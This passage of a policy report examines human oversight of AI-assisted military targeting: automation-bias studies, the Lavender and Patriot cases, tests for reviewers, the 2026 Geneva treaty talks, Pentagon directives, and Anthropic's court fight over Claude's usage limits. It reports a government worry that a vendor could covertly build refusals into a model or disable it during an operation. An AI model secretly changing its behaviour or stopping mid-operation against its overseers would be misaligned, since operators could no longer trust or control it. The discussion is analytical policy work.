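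Advice can also shift judgements that have no correct answer, such as how many civilians to put at risk. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 48% changed their choice. The proportion was almost identical for robot and human advisers, although several cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals. The adviser then argued for protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. The study had no comparison group that received no advice, so it is hard to say how many would have changed their choice anyway.

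### What a laboratory task cannot show

The participants in these experiments were not making decisions that could kill anyone, and none had been awake for 20 hours. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task, which they designed to make the stakes feel serious, does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. The time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions* came from a countdown. In a hospital it usually comes from the number of cases, and a targeting cell is more like a hospital in this respect.

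The error rate is also unrealistic, because the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. A system that unreliable would not stay in service long, and a better one may make reviewers more complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Laboratory figures could therefore understate how often reviewers approve a good system's rare mistakes.

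The aircraft task could measure errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In targeting, for example, a reviewer might not look for a school because the software hasn't flagged one.

Participants also know that researchers are watching. Another commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether this made the Israeli personnel more careful. On the other hand, a real headquarters has lawyers, experienced analysts and second opinions, which an online survey lacks. The experiments show that deference varies greatly with the conditions, so their results can't be used as the rate for a particular unit.

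### Patriot in 2003

In 2003, the American air-defence system Patriot was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Their sources include the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident involving a Royal Air Force Tornado.

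Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated decision aid made an error and established practice in the organisation favoured the automated settings. This differs somewhat from automation bias in an individual. If standing procedures require a crew to trust the machine more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the cause to senior commanders, not the operator. A unit could then shoot down its allies even if every crew member did well in the aircraft experiment.

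### Lavender in Gaza

The evidence on Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza, is much weaker. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender as a database of people. It gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. The paper notes that this description comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

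*Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a commenter on Schneier on Security, says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and that, according to reports, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Responsible Statecraft attributes a similar account, of approvals cut to a few seconds, to +972 Magazine. *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) relays a social media post saying that the IDF accepted a 10% error rate. All of these accounts are second-hand. If there were 37,000 targets and each approval took 20 seconds, one person working eight hours a day could have approved the whole list in 26 days.

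According to Wood and colleagues, Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action. An article in the journal JUSTICE likewise says that only a military commander in the IDF can make the final decision to use force. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

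The official reply does not contradict the allegation, because it concerns who approved the strikes and not how long approval took. Kahn and colleagues do contradict it, but if they are right, the problem lies in the confidence threshold instead. When commanders accept nominations at a low level of confidence, a reviewer can follow the rules carefully and still approve many wrong targets. Longer reviews would help against haste, but reducing these errors would require a stricter threshold.

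The IDF has also described a related system, known as Gospel or Habsora, that nominates buildings as targets. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has likened Gospel to a glorified Excel sheet. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is sceptical of some reports about the system but points out that the IDF doesn't explain what happens when it and the human analysts disagree. The same information would be useful for Lavender. Without records of review times and refusals, outsiders can't determine whether Lavender's reviewers were making decisions.

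### What the review time buys

At 20 seconds per case, a reviewer handles 180 cases an hour. Suppose 10 of every 100 nominated targets are wrong. If the reviewer catches 30% of these, she approves 7 wrong targets, and if she catches 80%, she approves 2. The number of wrong approvals is the number of nominations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer misses.

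The table assumes, for illustration, that a reviewer who catches 80% may need either 20 seconds or five minutes per case.

| | 20 seconds, catches 30% | 20 seconds, catches 80% | 5 minutes, catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per reviewer per hour | 180 | 180 | 12 |
| Wrong nominations among them | 18 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Wrong targets approved per hour | 12.6 | 3.6 | 0.24 |
| Wrong targets approved per 100 cases | 7 | 2 | 2 |
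| Reviewers needed for 180 cases an hour | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Whether a person catches a machine's mistake depends on the kind of evidence as well as the time allowed. The cadets had at most ten seconds to look at each aircraft and still rejected most of the wrong advice, because the evidence was in the picture. Twenty seconds might be enough to see that a supposed tank is a bus, but it is not enough to establish from months of phone records that a man belongs to an armed group.

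More nominations mean more missed errors, even if the reviewer's catch rate stays the same. By Shereshevsky's figures, the human-led process produces 100 nominations in a year and the AI system produces 100 in two days. A reviewer who misses 7 wrong targets a year with the human-led process would miss 7 every two days with the AI system.

### A test for reviewers

The catch rate determines how many wrong targets get approved, but it doesn't appear in any log, so an army has to measure it. The duty to verify targets is a legal reason to do so, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* discusses how this duty applies when software nominates targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't help because it excludes systems that only recommend targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

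A separate team can test reviewers by planting false nominations in their ordinary queue. The team takes closed cases and changes a decisive fact in each, so that the phone now belongs to the suspect's brother, for example, or a family has moved into the building. The planted cases have the usual format and a convincing score. A safeguard later in the process must stop them from reaching a weapon. The team should also plant some correct nominations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would pass the test.

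Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with any precision takes a fair number of cases. If she catches 8 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%.

Some reviewers should get the same cases without the machine's recommendation. If they catch 80% of the errors and reviewers who see the recommendation catch 30%, seeing it is causing reviewers to miss errors. If both groups catch 30%, the likely causes are poor evidence or too little time, and training people to distrust the software would not help.

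Planted cases test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that the testers thought of. If the testers and the software share a false belief about how fighters behave, no planted case will reveal it. Planting also raises the share of wrong cases in the queue, and reviewers who expect traps may be more alert than usual. If so, the test overstates how well they catch mistakes when no test is running, although an army that planted cases continuously would keep the extra alertness.

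Refusal rates are easy to collect. If 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong and a reviewer has refused none in several hundred, she is not filtering anything. A higher rate is much weaker evidence that she is, because someone who refuses 10 of 100 cases at random will, on average, catch one wrong target and reject nine right ones. If a commander sets a quota for refusals, reviewers will meet it whether or not they examine the cases. The right rate also falls as the software improves.

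Reviewers can also be wrong to reject a machine's output. The combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the output and shot the aircraft down. An army should therefore record which outputs reviewers rejected and whether they were right to. It should also track what happened to the reviewers who refused. If they tend to lose their posts, other reviewers will have noticed and may approve outputs they would otherwise reject.

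Software can enforce a minimum review time by keeping the approval button locked for a set period. This prevents the 300 approvals with one click and forces the army to hire reviewers or attack fewer targets. But it guarantees only that reviewers wait, not that they consider the decision. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described staying active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily thinking about its content, and no single behaviour reliably indicated good or bad oversight. Recording which files a reviewer opened likewise doesn't show whether the reviewer thought about them.

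Testers can use the planted cases to choose the period, by varying the time per case and finding the shortest time at which reviewers still catch 80% of the errors. That time will probably differ between vehicles in the open and people identified from their phone records.

**Independent information.** The reviewer should have at least one source that the nominating software has not selected or summarised, such as raw video or a report from someone who has seen the place. Ideally, she should record her own view before seeing the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They base this on an experiment about planning healthy meals, so it would need to be tested on targeting.

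An explanation from the software comes from the same system that may have made the mistake, so it is not independent information. It can still make people more willing to accept the output, as it did in *Black Box Warfare*. Two sources can also share an origin without the reviewer knowing it, for example if an analyst's report and the software's score both rest on one intercepted call. Independent checks also take a lot of staff time. RUSI observes that cross-checking Gospel's output against several human sources would occupy many of the analysts the software was meant to free.

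All four measures get harder to apply as the machines improve. If only one nomination in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 180 cases an hour sees a real error about every five and a half hours, and nearly all the mistakes she sees are planted. Even if she catches just 30% of the real errors, only 0.07 wrong targets per 100 nominations get through, far fewer than the 2 that a good reviewer lets through today. A state that requires a human decision for its own sake would still have to test its reviewers and accept the delay.

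## Putting the rule into treaties and national policy

An army has no explicit duty to test its reviewers, or to keep its drones from choosing whom to kill, until a government puts that duty into a treaty, law or order. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and an attempt to start negotiating one failed in Geneva in November 2026. National rules take less time to write than treaties, but governments can also change them more quickly. The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

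### Three routes to a treaty

States could add a protocol to the CCW. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, so governments that build autonomous weapons would help to write the rules for them. But under the consensus rule, any one of them can stop a text that the other 127 support. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, notes that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (Its parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but that one is about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.)

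Even if adopted by consensus, a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to accept it. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then decline to join it. A veto would also stop other states from making the rule under the CCW.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote. Its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations, but it can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty and let that conference vote as well. It did this for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Assembly also includes the roughly one third of the 193 UN members that are outside the CCW. Egypt is one of them. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president of the Geneva conference over the exclusion of several non-member states from the negotiations.

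Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as the states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 did. They could invite only governments that already accept an aim such as banning weapons that select people as targets. Opponents then could not weaken the wording or delay the work.

The disadvantage is that the major military powers may stay out. Suppose 100 states ban weapons that select people, and the United States, Russia and Israel don't join. All three could still send a drone to search a trench for soldiers, as long as they followed international humanitarian law. A member at war with one of them would have given up a weapon that its enemy kept. If the treaty covered production and sales, though, factories in member states still could not make such drones for anyone, and allies outside the treaty would have to plan joint operations around the members' obligations.

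If the major powers do take part, the risk is that the wording will be weak. In September 2026 Russia accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" while leaving each state to choose its own forms of control. Every major power could join a CCW protocol built on that phrase without taking any drones out of service. A treaty among willing states would probably keep a stricter rule, but it would not bind the governments most likely to use the weapons.

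A General Assembly process falls between the two. Opponents can attend and try to weaken the text, but they can't veto it. Supporters would also have the UN's authority behind them, which a self-selected group lacks.

### The Geneva conference

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty within one year. The CCW's expert group had agreed in September on the elements of a possible instrument, so states had a text to start from. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half its membership. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states wanted a new law.

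The United States wanted a slower and weaker process. It proposed a five-year mandate for talks on a non-binding agreement, according to 72news.ru's *Россия и США выступили против ограничений автономного оружия* (2026), which relays Reuters. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

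Russia spent much of the week on procedure. On the first day it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. States then held most of their discussions informally and in private. On the Thursday, Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

The proposed compromise was already modest. The news agency AFP saw a draft that would have launched negotiations towards a "framework protocol", according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The protocol would essentially have written down how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and explored ways to implement it. Further rules, possibly including a ban on machines deciding to kill people, could have followed "where appropriate".

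The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The expert group will write the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

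This goes slightly further than the group's previous mandate, which since 2023 had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (UN, 2025). The group now has to produce the instrument itself. But the experts must agree on the text by consensus and the CCW's parties must then adopt it by consensus, so any government can block it at either stage. Even if adopted, a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accepted it.

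Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a fund that supports campaigns for international law, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate rules nothing out, but Fihn also has a point about the delay, because armed forces will go on buying and using these weapons until 2028.

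It is less clear who was responsible. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates had sought consensus and that Russia had not acted in good faith. But the conference's president said "some delegations" objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Løvold, of Lex International, blames the United States as well.

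This is hard to settle because once Russia had used its veto, no other government had to reveal whether it would have done the same. The American proposal for a non-binding agreement is good evidence that the United States would have resisted a binding one, but not that it would have blocked the talks alone.

### The votes in the General Assembly

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC cited the same figure when it urged states to act on the resolution's call to negotiate an instrument.

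Support has hardly changed since the first such resolution in 2023, which the First Committee approved by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (UN, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). In 2025 the committee's vote was 156 to 5, again with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The full Assembly votes later, usually with more states present. It adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024), and the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

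The requests have become more demanding, though, and their supporters have kept nearly all their votes. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report. In 2024 it created a new UN forum for discussing the weapons. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". By 2026 the call was to negotiate.

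The opposition has changed more than the support. The five states that voted against in 2023 were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Israel abstained that year, and the United States neither abstained nor voted against. By December 2025, Israel and the United States were both voting against.

The 163 supporters could easily pass a resolution convening a treaty conference if they all voted for it, but they might not. The 2025 resolution left the work with the CCW, and a government can vote for negotiations there while opposing a separate process that Russia and the United States would boycott. Support for having a rule is wide, but it is unclear from the vote how many states would negotiate one without the major powers.

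### Why the opponents object

Russia, the United States and Israel all object that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to 72news.ru. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* adds that they considered the demands for a new protocol premature and excessive.

There is a serious case for relying on existing law rather than a new ban. An army that uses a drone indiscriminately breaks the law whether or not the drone is autonomous. If states fix a definition now, the technology may soon make it obsolete, and a badly worded ban may outlaw a gun that protects a ship's crew. These arguments address the worry about unlawful killings, but not the objection to machines choosing even lawful targets.

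Russia also objects to the choice of forum. In 2023 it told the First Committee that the resolution sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, particularly the expert group. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) confirmed Russia's interest in "a substantive discussion" of military AI at relevant international forums. An argument in Russia's favor is that the CCW works by consensus, so it can't produce rules that the main owners of the weapons reject. But that argument is harder to accept now that Russia has used the CCW to keep negotiations from starting.

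At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate complained of "accusatory, politicized statements against States Parties" by non-governmental observers, according to the United Nations transcript. He said the rules of procedure give them no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. Russia let them take part in that meeting on the condition that they spoke only about their specialities and accused no state, and it warned that this set no precedent for November.

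The United States objects to international governance of AI as such. When it voted against a separate resolution on military AI in 2025, its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this position to President Donald Trump's call for the United States to win a race in AI. It also notes that the country had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, under the previous president. In Geneva, the American delegation said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week, but it still hesitated to accept a treaty.

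Supporters of a treaty worry about armed groups and criminal organisations as well as the major powers. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that such groups could find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit these weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). This is one reason a treaty might be worth having even without Russia or the United States, since it could restrict trade in these weapons in its member countries.

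### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. (The current administration calls it the Department of War.)

Suppose a company offers the army a drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers and attacks them. Officials first check whether the drone has any mode in which it can select and engage targets without an operator. If it doesn't, it is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. This drone has such a mode, so they check the exemptions. One covers supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force such as jamming. All the exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only when the target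 is equipment, so a drone that hunts soldiers needs the full review.

The review has two stages. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before a unit can field it, the weapon needs approval again from the same officials, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment, whether it has passed realistic tests, and whether it stays within the time and area limits its commander sets. If the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review, the lawyers must still examine the weapon.

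The 2023 revision created a working group to handle the reviews and added steps against unintended bias in AI, but it left the criteria for approving weapons unchanged (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*).

Like the ICRC's position, the directive treats weapons that target people more strictly than defensive weapons that target objects. But the ICRC wants states to prohibit weapons that target people, while the directive only requires officials to sign off on them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has shared little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are.

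### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces decide what to fire at. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to Bloomberg's account, as carried by NDTV, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war.

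The doctrine also says that AI-enhanced decisions pose "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. Doctrine describes how staffs should work, so the new chapter doesn't exempt any weapon from the directive's review. The chapter could still influence that review, because officials who expect AI to initiate attacks may come to regard less human involvement as appropriate.

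On 5 June the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on speeding up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September. Under the White House text, the update should account for rapidly evolving AI and ensure the adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

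The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A swarm could meet that definition if a person monitored it and corrected it after a wrong strike. The memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the Pentagon built the new directive around controllability instead of judgment, it could move from human decisions towards human supervision without saying so. This is only a possible reading. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise says only that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

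Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive. It may be late, or it may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so part of the policy may never become public.

Congress could limit these changes by passing a law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes in detail. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, along with the requirement of appropriate human judgment. It would also say more about what that requirement involves:

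- Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or shut it down.
- A fail-safe must let them take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic by which it selected its targets.
- The department must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

The records would be an improvement, because investigators could use them to check what the machine had done, but none of the four provisions requires a person to approve a target. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

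The draft's only categorical ban would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation. Software could still choose the targets, provided a human decided to launch, because the draft leaves out a ban on AI nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

A committee draft has no legal force until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it, which had apparently not happened by the end of November. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and a Pentagon memo of 30 November still treated legislation for such a command as only a possibility.

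That memo concerns the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. The command would unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

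The command's official mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange". The mission statement doesn't mention human judgment, though the directive would still apply. The new command would be a powerful advocate for autonomous weapons inside the Pentagon, with a reason to find reviews too slow and to ask for waivers.

### China, Russia and the United Kingdom

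China's stated policy would prohibit very little, although it sounds stricter than the American one. In a 2022 paper for the CCW's experts, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a drone that can be switched off would be allowed. This may explain how China could express support for, or openness to, a new protocol in Geneva while developing autonomous weapons.

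Russia regards existing law as sufficient and has no published equivalent of the Pentagon's review.

The United Kingdom said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Like the American "appropriate levels", this wording lets the government decide what involvement is appropriate in each case. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that opposed a binding law in Geneva and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states said they supported a new protocol or would consider one. These reports are hard to reconcile unless some of these governments would join negotiations but argue for few obligations. France's proposal for a partly binding text fits that explanation.

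### How easily each rule can change

| Instrument | Who can change it | How to get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Its parties, by consensus | Withdraw on a year's notice, or after the war if the state is fighting when the year ends |
| Treaty among willing states | Its parties, by the majority the treaty sets | Withdraw on the treaty's own terms |
| General Assembly resolution | The Assembly, by vote | Ignore it, since it doesn't bind |
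| Act of Congress | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Use any waiver that Congress wrote into it |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Ask the president for an exception |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders | Get a waiver of the review from the Deputy Secretary |
| US targeting doctrine | The Joint Chiefs of Staff | Depart from it when a commander judges this necessary |

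The executive branch controls all the American instruments now in force. NSPM-11 cancelled a memorandum the previous president had signed less than two years earlier, and by its own terms it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The targeting doctrine was revised twice in about 19 months, and the latest public version is from 2018. The directive lasted just over ten years before its first major revision, but NSPM-11 now requires the Pentagon to reconsider it every year.

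An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than a Pentagon directive, and a treaty harder still. That helps only if the wording leaves officials little discretion. The Senate committee would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but the Pentagon would still decide which levels are appropriate. A ban on machines selecting people as targets would leave much less discretion, even in a directive, because officials would have to delete it or waive it openly.

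The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, so the American safeguard is weakest in wartime, when commanders most want new weapons. By contrast, a state that gave notice during a long war that it was leaving a CCW protocol would remain bound, at least in law, until the fighting ended.

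## Putting the rule into supply contracts and into the machine

Companies and engineers can limit the use of autonomous weapons even without a treaty or a government order. A company can refuse to supply its software for certain attacks, and engineers can build a weapon or an AI model that won't carry them out. The AI company Anthropic tried to keep such a limit in its dealings with the Pentagon, and in 2026 two courts issued opposite rulings on the consequences.

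### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

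The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on another military platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

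No law specifically forbids autonomous weapons, so such a clause would let the Pentagon use Claude to choose and attack people, as long as each attack complied with the law of armed conflict.

Anthropic's own limit was also fairly narrow. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that it allowed Claude to be used in weapons development. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This use would not have breached the limit if people decided on the strikes.

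Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The district court later observed that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

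Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

### Two rulings

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no proper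 chance to respond beforehand.

The government's account of the risk changed during the case. The Pentagon first warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Any new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon tests it before use. The government then said its "true concern" was that the company might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery, according to an Anthropic filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

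The ruling protects a company from punishment for its terms, but it doesn't oblige the government to accept them, so it would not have kept the limits in force. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and it could have bought a model from someone else.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that a company manipulates its model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. Henderson thought that "manipulate" covers only subversive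 or deceptive acts, because it comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing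 because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the appeals ruling stands, it will discourage suppliers from training their limits into their models. Trained limits are more effective than contract clauses, which don't change what a model can do. But the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, so a company that moves its limit from the contract into the model gives the government a legal ground for excluding it.

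### Who should set the limit

The government's main argument is about democratic command. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the American people, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology puts operations at risk even if it intends no sabotage. Katsas recognised that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, and that an unconstrained one might hallucinate targets. He concluded that the president and the defense secretary must weigh these dangers.

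The argument is strongest when a company can influence a particular operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The district court treated this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. But an executive who grants exceptions by telephone is helping to decide which operations go ahead. A limit with no exceptions would give the company less power over a war.

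The argument is weaker against terms that both sides know in advance. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier. Drug manufacturers that refuse to sell their products for executions make executions harder to carry out, but the state still has the authority to decide on them.

Supporters of a ban have their own reason to worry about accountability, because voters did not choose Anthropic's limits and would have no say if the company dropped them. Congress could set limits by law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

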